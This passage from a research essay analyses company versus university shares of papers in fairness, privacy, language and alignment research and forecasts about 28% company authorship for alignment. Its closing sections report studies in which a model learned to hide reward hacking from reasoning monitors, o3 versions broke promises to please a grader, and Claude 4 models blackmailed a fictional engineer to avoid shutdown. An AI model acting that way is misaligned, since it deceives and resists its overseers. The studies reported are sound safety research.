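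The trend is better evidence that fairness is unusual. From 2018 to 2022, companies' share of papers stayed level at the fairness conferences while it rose by eight percentage points at the general ones. Differences between venues could also explain some of this gap. Bosten and Kleinberg find that EMNLP and the workshops diverged after 2016, mostly because company papers surged at EMNLP. But Ahmed and colleagues found that companies' share of responsible AI papers was also roughly level at the general conferences. Differences between venues can't explain that, so fairness needs another explanation. Privacy and robustness have no comparable series, so companies' low share at PETS could be mostly a venue effect.

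In computer science, it is normal for companies' share of papers to stay level. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) covers 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Before 2012, companies' share was similar at AI conferences and at the others. It then rose at all ten AI conferences, while the other 47, on subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, showed no consistent trend. Fairness research behaved like most of computer science, and the rest of AI was the exception. It may therefore be more useful to ask what drew companies into the rest of AI but not into fairness.

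### Companies moved into language research

In language research, by contrast, companies' share clearly rose. Bosten and Kleinberg find that the share of papers with a company author stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, only 2.7% of papers were written entirely by company authors.

*The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) defined industry more narrowly, counting only the 100 largest technology companies on a stock exchange list. This definition excludes OpenAI, among others, and gives much lower figures, but industry's share still rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022.

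Nearly two thirds of the field's papers still have no company author, and the company share has only risen to the AI average. The field differs from fairness in the direction that share has moved.

Companies' share of language research rose even though several of the six causes were present there too, including plenty of students and materials that were often public. Abdalla and colleagues looked up one author from each paper at ACL 2022, another leading conference, and at least 37% were students. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024).

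Three other causes were weaker or missing in language research, which came to need more computing power, fed directly into products and mostly didn't criticise anyone. Abdalla and colleagues found that companies' research topics often match their businesses. Salesforce, which depends on communication with customers, concentrated on dialogue systems, and Google's parent company published heavily on machine translation. Computing needs and commercial value grew at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

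### Was it computing power?

Ahmed and Wahed argue that unequal computing power explains much of the change. They start from 2012, when AlexNet won an image recognition contest and surprised most of the field by showing that graphics processors (GPUs) could make neural networks far more effective. They used the non-AI conferences to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without this breakthrough, then compared the estimates with the actual numbers.

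| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | about 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | about 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | about 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | about 6 fewer |

The same method showed no such jump at software engineering conferences. The study is therefore good evidence that deep learning brought companies in, but weaker evidence that computing power was the reason. The 2012 contest also showed that neural networks could be worth a lot of money, so companies would have had a reason to do more research even if GPUs had been free.

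Besiroglu and colleagues compared 25 machine learning topics, using about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021. A 10% rise in computing-related words in abstracts went with a 1.7% fall in the proportion of papers written only by academics. In language modelling the fall was 2.8%. The word list is loose, since it includes "size", "memory" and "months" as well as "GPU". Topics that need more computing may also be more profitable, which could explain part of the fall.

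Both studies are now old, but newer measurements show that the hardware gap persists. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among papers that gave enough detail, those with a company author reported 85% more GPU capacity than others from the same year, conference series and topic.

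Yet most papers don't need much hardware. Of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count, 36% used one or two GPUs and only 12% used nine or more. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar systems. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, with no significant difference between academic and industry papers. Of about 6,500 papers, including some rejected ones, 22% had a senior author in industry and 74% had one in academia.

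The two studies disagree about the hardware gap partly because they classify papers differently. Chen and colleagues check whether a paper has any company author, while Hao and colleagues use the senior author's affiliation. Both studies also rely on incomplete reporting. Only about one in six papers in Hao and colleagues' data gives the number of GPUs, and in a follow-up survey 46% of first authors reported using more than their papers stated. Neither study counts the computing a company does when researchers send prompts to its model.

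Computing costs keep universities from training the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, of which companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. But researchers in a field can write thousands of papers without any of them training such a model.

Fairness fits the pattern, since a study of lending data or discrimination law needs hardly any computing and companies' share is low. Robustness fits less well, because companies' share is probably about average even though researchers could run the classic experiments on a single graphics card. If that estimate is right, low computing needs alone don't keep companies' share low. Hao and colleagues found that papers on security, a category that includes both robustness and privacy, used fewer GPUs than other papers, but the difference wasn't statistically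 significant.

### Public data and proofs

Public datasets and products that anyone can observe made much of the best-known university work possible in all three fields. Companies could use them too, so openness doesn't explain why companies did less of the research. Robustness could provide a test of whether access matters, because the earlier image classifiers were open while many of the leading language models are closed. If access matters, universities' share of robustness papers should have fallen as the field moved to language models, but nobody seems to have counted the papers to check.

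The prediction about formal problems mostly fails. Company researchers helped write the founding definitions in fairness and differential privacy, and they favour the technical topics in both fields. The differential privacy sessions at PETS are an exception, because they had few company authors.

University researchers can write proofs without special access, but proofs also suit companies because they rarely embarrass an employer.

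### Findings that companies avoid, or don't need

Some of the best evidence that outsiders find it easier to criticise companies comes from PETS 2026, where none of the 20 papers on tracking, apps and regulation had a company author. If company authors were as likely to write on these topics as on any other, that would happen only about 5% of the time. One respondent to Laufer and colleagues' survey of the FAccT community said, "Some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research." Besiroglu and colleagues make a similar argument, citing Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, and suggest that tenured academics are especially well placed to criticise large models.

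*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a study of generative AI research, points the same way, though less strongly. It finds that 6% of academic papers (217) and 4% of corporate papers (67) deal with high-risk areas after a system's release. But researchers who are free to criticise don't always do so, and neither group had a paper on the risk that users become addicted to AI systems or form relationships with them.

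Robustness doesn't fit this explanation. Google researchers helped discover that tiny changes to an input could fool neural networks, and they published the finding. Perhaps it was easy to publish because the weakness affected everyone's networks, not just Google's.

The other possibility is that companies have little to gain. Besiroglu and colleagues list several reasons for a company to publish, such as attracting recruits, impressing investors and stopping rivals from patenting an idea. But publishing also gives knowledge away. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, Färber and Tampakis (2023) cite work by Hartmann and Henkel suggesting that companies do AI research in the first place partly because data is central to many technology companies' business and they own a lot of it.

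These motives fit the privacy papers that Google and Visa wrote about their own businesses. They also fit companies' low share of fairness research, which patents rarely cite. But IBM, Google and Microsoft publish on responsible AI at rates similar to those of elite universities, so some large companies evidently find this work worthwhile.

Reluctance to criticise and lack of profit are hard to tell apart, because either would lead companies to publish few papers on fairness. Sorting fairness papers by whether they examine a particular company's product could separate the two explanations. If companies mainly avoid criticism, their researchers should be missing from papers on particular products but not from papers on public datasets. If companies mainly lack a commercial reason, their researchers should be scarce in both.

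Companies' low share of papers could also mean that they do the research but keep it private. Some evidence suggests that companies generally share less of their work than academics do. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. About 81% of the all-academic teams released their code, and the statistical model implies about 49% for all-company teams. These figures don't measure how much fairness or privacy work companies never publish.

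### Weighing the causes

In the table, "supported" means only that a field's pattern fits the prediction. The last column shows whether the cause was also present in language research, where companies' share rose anyway.

| Possible cause | Fairness | Privacy | Robustness | Present in language research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low computing costs | Supported | Untested | Contradicted, if companies' share is average | Partly, and less over time |
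| Public materials | Supported | Supported | Untested | Yes |
| Formal problems | Contradicted | Mostly contradicted | Untested | Rarely |
| Criticism is easier from outside | Supported | Supported | Contradicted | Rarely relevant |
| Companies gain little | Supported | Supported | Untested | No |
| More students and more reason to publish | Contradicted | Untested | Supported, if companies' share is average | Yes |

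Student labour is probably a large part of why universities write most AI papers. But that would make the company share similar in every field, so it can't explain why the share in fairness is so low or why it stayed level. At PETS, the difference could still be a venue effect.

Commercial value and freedom to criticise therefore seem to best explain why universities kept a large share of fairness and privacy research. Low computing costs may also have contributed in fairness. The same causes may or may not apply to alignment research.

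### Keeping the papers without keeping the influence

Universities can keep their share of a field's papers and still lose influence over it. AI papers with a company author tend to be cited more than others, as in fairness research, and Färber and Tampakis find that these papers also receive considerably more attention online.

Computing power explains little of the difference in how often papers are cited. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capacity had 84–90% of the total capacity each year but only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. Hiring may matter more. Färber and Tampakis cite a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that academics with more influential work were more likely to move to industry.

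Many researchers who stay at universities also have ties to companies. Among the ACL 2022 authors whose details Abdalla and colleagues could find online, 66% of faculty had received company funding, and 74% of students had held a company internship or scholarship. These figures come from natural language processing research and may be lower in fairness, where more authors are lawyers and philosophers.

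The academic share of a field could also hold steady while a few rich universities, often working with companies, write more and more of the papers. Ahmed and Wahed find that companies increased their presence at AI conferences mainly through joint papers, with about 41 more per conference each year, compared with eight more written by companies alone. Most of the extra joint papers were with the top 50 universities, while universities ranked 301–500 published about a quarter fewer papers than they otherwise would have.

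## What do the three fields predict for alignment research, and does the record so far fit?

If alignment research resembles the comparison fields, about 28% of its papers should have a company author, more than in fairness research and less than in AI as a whole. Nobody has measured this share. Partial counts fit the broader prediction that companies write a minority of the papers but receive a large part of the citations. The comparison may partly fail because most companies publish little about fairness, while the leading AI companies seem to devote at least as much of their research to safety as universities do.

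### A forecast from two anchors

The forecast's low anchor is an any-industry share of 21.5%, the midpoint of the yearly figures for the three fairness conferences. Its high anchor is 37%, the any-industry share at ten general AI conferences in 2022. The evidence on privacy and robustness is too thin to give either field its own anchor. The low anchor may be slightly too high, because the company share is 17% at PETS and about 20% in the studies that *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews.

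The table matches each subject in alignment research to an anchor. A 2026 count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, sorts 2,328 papers into 17 subjects. A subject gets the high anchor if work on it often needs large-scale training or access to a company's systems.

| Subject | Papers | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training (further training to make a model behave as intended) | 457 | 37% |
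| Safeguards (filters and other protections against misuse) | 199 | 37% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 37% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (for example, of help with cyberattacks) | 55 | 37% |
| Monitoring (watching a model for signs of bad behaviour) | 53 | 37% |
| Control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned) | 9 | 37% |
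| Model organisms (models that researchers make misbehave in order to study them) | 5 | 37% |
| Interpretability | 657 | 21.5% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 21.5% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 21.5% |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 45 | 21.5% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 21.5% |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 21.5% |
| Policy, forecasting, biological risk and AI welfare | 39 | 21.5% |

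The high anchor applies to 942 papers and the low anchor to 1,386, so the forecast is

(942 × 37% + 1,386 × 21.5%) ÷ 2,328 = 27.8%

Several of these assignments are debatable. The assignment of interpretability matters most because it is the largest subject. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, suggest that interpretability may suit academia particularly well, because researchers can improve the techniques without using the largest models and the results are well suited to papers. But companies do a lot of interpretability research too. The assignment of alignment training could be reversed, since a university group can retrain a small open-weight model fairly cheaply.

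Robustness is also an awkward case, because the best guess for the company share of classic robustness research is about 35%, much closer to the high anchor.

| Subjects at the high anchor | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.5% |
| Main assignment, without alignment training | 485 | 24.7% |
| Only alignment training, safeguards, scalable oversight and monitoring | 873 | 27.3% |
| Main assignment | 942 | 27.8% |
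| Main assignment, plus robustness and red-teaming | 1,526 | 31.7% |
| Main assignment, plus interpretability | 1,599 | 32.1% |
| All | 2,328 | 37.0% |

The third row assumes that commercial value, rather than the need for large models, decides the anchor. The forecast hardly changes, because those four subjects are also the most likely to improve a product. This is useful because commercial value explained the pattern in fairness and privacy better than computing costs did.

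A different mix of subjects doesn't change the percentage much either. *Whose Safety?* sorts 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences into similar subjects, and applying the same assignment to them gives 26%. Excluding robustness and red-teaming from the main count, because they overlap with a comparison field, gives 30%.

The choice of venue is a bigger worry. The low company share in fairness was measured at specialist conferences, but 97% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* appeared at general machine learning and language conferences, where company authors are more common. If venue partly explains the low share in fairness, 28% is too low for alignment.

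The forecast is only an illustration. It rests on two numbers and a set of judgement calls, and however those calls are made, the result must fall between 21.5% and 37%. The method therefore can't predict a value for alignment research outside the range of the comparison fields.

The comparison fields also suggest four patterns that don't depend on the exact percentage:

- Company authors should be most common on subjects that need large models or improve products.
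- Companies should devote less of their research to alignment than universities do, as with fairness.
- Company papers should get more citations than others.
- The company share should stay roughly level as the field grows.

### From nine papers to 999

For the 2026 conference count, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model separated safety research on advanced AI from work on truthfulness, reliability, fairness and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to a subject and scored, on a seven-point scale, how central safety was to the paper.

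| Year | Papers on safety | Safety's share of the total | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

There were more safety papers in 2026 than in 2025, even though the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences. Three quarters of all the papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the totals mostly reflect recent research. Robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

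The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is fuzzy, but the growth doesn't seem to depend on where one model drew it. *Whose Safety?* finds a rise from 34 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025 at its ten conferences. In 2025 safety overtook AI ethics, which had 1,213 papers. Its count is not fully independent of the earlier one, since the two share three conferences and both used DeepSeek models. However, *Whose Safety?* also ran its first screening step on a sample with a model from a different family, and the two models' decisions on whether to keep a paper matched for 98% of papers.

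Definitions affect the breakdown by subject more than the trend. *Whose Safety?* covers more conferences than the other count but includes only 127 papers on adversarial robustness, compared with 298. It puts robustness research on narrow models, such as image classifiers, in a separate category.

### Three frontier developers have an author on 5–10% of the papers

To find out who wrote or supported the papers, the compilers of the conference count searched the first pages and acknowledgements of about 2,300 of them for the names of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. They then had a language model check each match.

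Under the lead-organisation rule, the top three are MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers (48 papers), Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). If a paper counts for any organisation with at least one author on it, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Other organisations therefore led about 60% of the papers with a Google DeepMind author, although the lenient rule for non-corporate organisations inflates that figure.

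The three developers' totals can't simply be added, because some papers may have authors from more than one of them. Together, the companies account for at least 107 papers, if every OpenAI and Anthropic paper also has a Google DeepMind author, and at most 232 (107 + 74 + 51), if no paper has authors from more than one company. That is between 4.7% and 10.1% of the 2,300 papers. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that raises the range to roughly 5–11%.

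The search list covered organisations known for safety work, so this figure is not the share for industry as a whole. A paper by researchers at a bank, a chipmaker or a less prominent AI company could easily go uncounted. The difference could be large, since at PETS, for instance, most company papers come from firms that don't build leading AI models.

If the 28% forecast is right, about 640 of the 2,300 papers have a company author, and between 410 and 530 of those come from companies other than the three frontier developers. The conference count can't show whether these other companies' papers exist.

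Established safety organisations account for a shrinking share of the field. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a tracked organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but the 2026 share is also lower than the share for all earlier years combined. About 600 papers in total had such a link, which implies about 450 of the roughly 1,330 published before 2026, or a third.

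The number of papers with such links still grew, from five to 150, but the rest of the field grew faster. The newcomers are probably mostly university researchers, since universities produce most AI papers, though some could work at companies or new safety organisations missing from the list.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much of the safety field, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, more than the 107 with a Google DeepMind author. The next most acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. Adjusting for outside influence on alignment research would therefore require considering one large foundation as well as companies.

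### Georgetown's rankings keep changing

In *The state of global AI safety research*, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory gave a much larger count, estimating that about 30,000 English-language articles on AI safety appeared from 2017 to 2022. The Observatory used a machine learning model to identify them in a database of scholarly articles, and it credits an organisation with an article if at least one author is affiliated with it. It has updated the data twice, in *Still a drop in the bucket* and on its current data page, *AI safety*.

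| Period | Leading by number of articles | Leading by highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | Universities including Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford | Google |
| 2018–2023 | Google | Carnegie Mellon |
| 2019–2024 | Carnegie Mellon (646) | Tsinghua (145) |

Universities led by volume and Google by influence only in the first edition. In the latest, Google has 363 articles, of which 119 are highly cited (among the 10% most cited from their year), placing it third on highly cited articles behind Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon. Some of the movement may come from better records of where authors work, which *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes, so changes in rank are weak evidence about changes in research.

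The advantage in citations per article is larger. Google's articles from 2019 to 2024 average 199.5 citations, compared with 90.3 for Carnegie Mellon and 56.5 for Tsinghua. A third of Google's articles are highly cited, as are 26% of Microsoft's and 20% of Carnegie Mellon's.

Georgetown doesn't publish a total for companies, but its figures allow a rough estimate. American organisations have 11,829 articles, which is 21% of the total, so there must be about 56,000 altogether. The counts for the ten most prolific companies add up to 1,787, with any joint articles counted more than once, so these companies have an author on at most about 3% of all articles. The six American companies among them have an author on at most 11% of the American articles.

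Those percentages are far below 28%, but they don't refute the forecast. They leave out every company below the top ten, and many articles lack affiliations. Georgetown's definition is also very broad. Prominent clusters in the first edition included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, so the count covers much of the comparison fields. It also includes journals as well as conferences. In fairness research, too, company shares were much lower in a broad keyword sample than at specialist conferences.

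The list of companies is more useful for judging how much the conference count misses. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, and Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) noted that OpenAI was not a major contributor in the first edition either. Google ranks first, followed by Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Tencent, Alibaba, Meta, Bosch, Nvidia and Baidu, which together have about four articles for every one of Google's.

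If the same ratio held for the 107 Google DeepMind papers at the machine learning conferences, the nine companies would have about 420 papers, which is within the 410 to 530 that the forecast requires from other companies. The match is partly luck, because Georgetown counts all of Google and a wider range of subjects, and some papers have authors from several companies. But it makes a total well above 10% plausible.

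### Companies favour training and evaluation

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy searched for technical research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that three frontier developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers that either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who listed the company as an affiliation.

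The table compares those papers with the conference count. The categories match only approximately, and the periods differ.

| Subject | Share of 80 company papers | Share of 2,328 conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (conferences: alignment training and scalable oversight) | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness (conferences: robustness and red-teaming) | 13% | 25% |
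| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
| Model organisms, control and multi-agent safety | 1% | 3% |

The first four rows broadly fit the assigned anchors. Companies concentrate more than the field does on improving human feedback and evaluating dangerous capabilities, both of which got the high anchor. They concentrate less on robustness. The gap in interpretability is small enough to be due to chance, given only 80 papers.

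Delaney and colleagues attribute company priorities to three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training on human feedback serves all three to some degree. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend. Similarly, in privacy research, Google and Visa published work they could build into products.

The last row fits less well. Control and model organisms got the high anchor because they often need capable models, but the companies published one paper on model organisms and none on control. Delaney and colleagues doubt that companies will gain much more incentive to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or "safety by design", which tries to build systems that are safe from the outset, for instance with formal proofs. Moving control and model organisms to the low anchor would change the forecast by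 only 0.1 percentage points, because they have just 14 conference papers between them. Still, the poor fit suggests that needing a large model is not enough to attract companies if the work doesn't help them commercially.

That part of the map may be out of date, since it ends in July 2024 and these were young subjects. It also leaves out papers led by university researchers with company coauthors, unless the company posted them. The arXiv search relied on particular words in the title, so it probably missed some relevant company research.

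*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* supports the same conclusion. It finds that companies' safety research concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while research on ethics and bias is much more prominent at universities. Its comparison is broader and includes the behaviour of systems in everyday use, which Delaney and colleagues excluded.

### The leading companies don't seem to avoid the subject

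*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* can also be used to test whether companies devote less of their research to safety than universities do. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search and a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

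The table uses the author-weighted figures, and the last row and column follow from them.

| | Six universities | Five companies | Companies' part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| Other generative AI research | 3,140 | 1,272 | 29% |
| Safety as a share of the group's research | 12% | 17% | – |

The 37% depends on which institutions are in the sample, so it is not an estimate of companies' share of safety research. Including another 50 universities would lower it a lot. Comparing the first two rows is more informative because both use the same institutions. Companies account for a larger share of the safety research than of the other research. The 100 firms with the most AI papers published less fairness research than the 100 universities did.

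The result may depend on Anthropic and OpenAI, which together have 126 of the companies' 1,527 author-weighted papers. If more than about two thirds of those 126 are on safety, the other three companies devote a smaller share of their research to it than the universities do. The method also favours Anthropic and OpenAI, because *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* collected papers and research posts from their websites but took the universities' papers only from a publication database.

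The pattern from fairness research may still hold for most of industry, but it doesn't seem to hold for developers that present safety as part of their purpose. Fairness research had few counterparts to these developers.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title, as either safety work or not. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

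Readers of the forum version of Finke's post raised serious objections. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke did not count, so the fall at Anthropic could be an artefact. Finke agreed to add the blog in a later version. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. Companies also keep most research on improving their best models private, so safety's share of published work is a poor guide to its share of all work.

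Even an accurate version would not show who writes alignment research. If a company doubled its yearly safety papers while the field's output quadrupled, the company's share of the field would halve, even if safety had become a larger share of the company's own output.

Counting people avoids some of these problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 70 technical safety organisations with an estimated 645 full-time staff, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These three developers account for about 13% of the total. With Meta and the smaller companies on the list, such as the interpretability firm Goodfire (29 staff), industry's share is about a quarter.

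That quarter is probably too high as a share of everyone doing safety research. The list includes some university groups but misses academics who work on safety outside groups known for it, as one commenter pointed out about their own part of academia. The staff numbers are also rough estimates, based mostly on organisations' websites, and include some groups that have closed.

### Company papers get more citations

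As predicted, the companies' research is cited more than the universities'. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, the companies' papers average 78 citations and the universities' 22.

The companies' lead would be larger if the data had included OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations.

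A few papers like that one can dominate an average, so the typical company paper has a smaller advantage than the average. But Google and Microsoft also do better on Georgetown's measure, the proportion of articles that reach the top 10%, which a single famous paper affects much less. As in fairness research, these advantages don't show that the companies' work is better.

### Which predictions hold?

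| Prediction | Result so far | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most papers have no company author | Probably fits | No full count of affiliations |
| About 28% have a company author | Untested | Same |
| Companies favour subjects that need large models or improve products | Mostly fits, but not for control and model organisms | 80 company papers, ending in July 2024 |
| Companies devote less of their research to the subject than universities do | Seems to fail for frontier developers; unknown for other companies | Five companies, two of them with extra data from their websites |
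| Company papers get more citations | Fits | Averages depend on a few famous papers |
| The company share stays level as the field grows | Untested | No yearly figures |

The first row is inferred by elimination. The three frontier developers have an author on at most about 11% of the conference papers. For most papers to have a company author, other companies would have to appear on another nearly 40% of the papers. That is unlikely, because it would exceed the share for all companies combined in AI generally.

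MATS leads more papers than any other tracked organisation, and many safety researchers work at nonprofits, so universities can't be assumed to write all the papers that companies don't. Specialist nonprofits seem to have a bigger role in alignment research than in the comparison fields, and a forecast based only on companies' share of papers can't predict the size of that role.

Someone could probably test the 28% figure in a few days by drawing 400 of the 2,328 papers at random and reading the affiliations on their title pages. If 28% of the sample had a company author, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, which would rule out both 21.5% and 37%.

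The sample of safety papers should be compared with a sample of other papers from the same conferences and years. The high anchor dates from 2022, and most of the safety papers are from 2025 and 2026, so part of any gap could reflect changes in AI research as a whole. Testing whether the company share has stayed level would need separate samples for 2024, 2025 and 2026. Earlier years would add little, because the three conferences accepted only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023.

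## Where does the comparison with alignment research fail?

The comparison is weakest on publication, because companies release many alignment findings in blog posts and safety reports, which conference counts miss. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to work on alignment than they had to work on fairness, and some alignment experiments need access to a developer's own training runs. Both differences suggest that the 28% forecast is a little too low. The role of nonprofits is a reason to lower it, but probably not by much.

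### Three experiments on developers' own models

The classic robustness experiments needed only public images and a graphics card. But alignment researchers often want to know how training changed a particular model, and only its developer has the training records. Three studies from 2026 show how much access to those records matters.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by altering the tests that grade a program.

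*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 = 4.1). In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The grading penalty therefore probably taught the model to hide its cheating, which is a problem for developers who read the reasoning to catch it.

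Only Google could have discovered this accident or checked whether it affected other models. But the run was small and not part of any production model, so an outside group could apply the same penalty on purpose to an open-weight model. Such an experiment needs a model that cheats by editing the tests, and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, has already trained two open-weight models that do this.

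Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether training on scores teaches a model to please the *grader*, the automated process that assigns the scores, at the expense of its users or developer. This is hard to test because the same behaviour usually pleases both the grader and the developer. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

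The team did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For their tests of coding style, Højmark and colleagues measure the effect of the belief as a difference in log-odds:

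Δ = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is how often a model does something when it believes that the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and p₂ is how often it does so when it believes the reverse. For the broken promises, Δ is 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one, so the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about two early in training and by about 68 later. The evidence comes from a single training run, and on the coding-style tests the trend was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the others.

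OpenAI had to supply the saved versions. Apollo Research, a separate organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied them with OpenAI, and the paper has authors from both. A university group could use the same method on open-weight models, as Højmark and colleagues also did. They found that beliefs about the grader shifted the coding style of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by an average of 33 percentage points, and that of Redwood Research's cheating version of the same model by 86 points. But developers of open-weight models usually release only the finished model, so an outside group would have to train a model itself to follow it through training.

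The third study is from Anthropic. In an earlier test, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and for training that would stop it. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, which cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%. The most efficient method was to train Claude on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, which matched the earlier approach's best result with about a 28th as much text.

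Any group that can retrain an open-weight model could try this method, but finding the cause of the blackmail would have been much harder from outside Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues trace it mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They could reach that explanation only because they knew what was in the training data. They could also test whether the improvement survived the later stages of training, which matters a lot for a method meant for real products.

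Outsiders could have done at least part of each of these studies. They can test general claims about how training affects models, but they mostly can't find out what went wrong in a particular commercial model.

### What outsiders can do with published data

Companies sometimes publish enough data for others to analyse. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a record of how well 13 of the company's models predicted text from its own codebase before any further training. The measure is *log-perplexity*:

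L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ)

N is the number of pieces of text, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A lower L means better prediction.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the record within days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability its models gave the correct text rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

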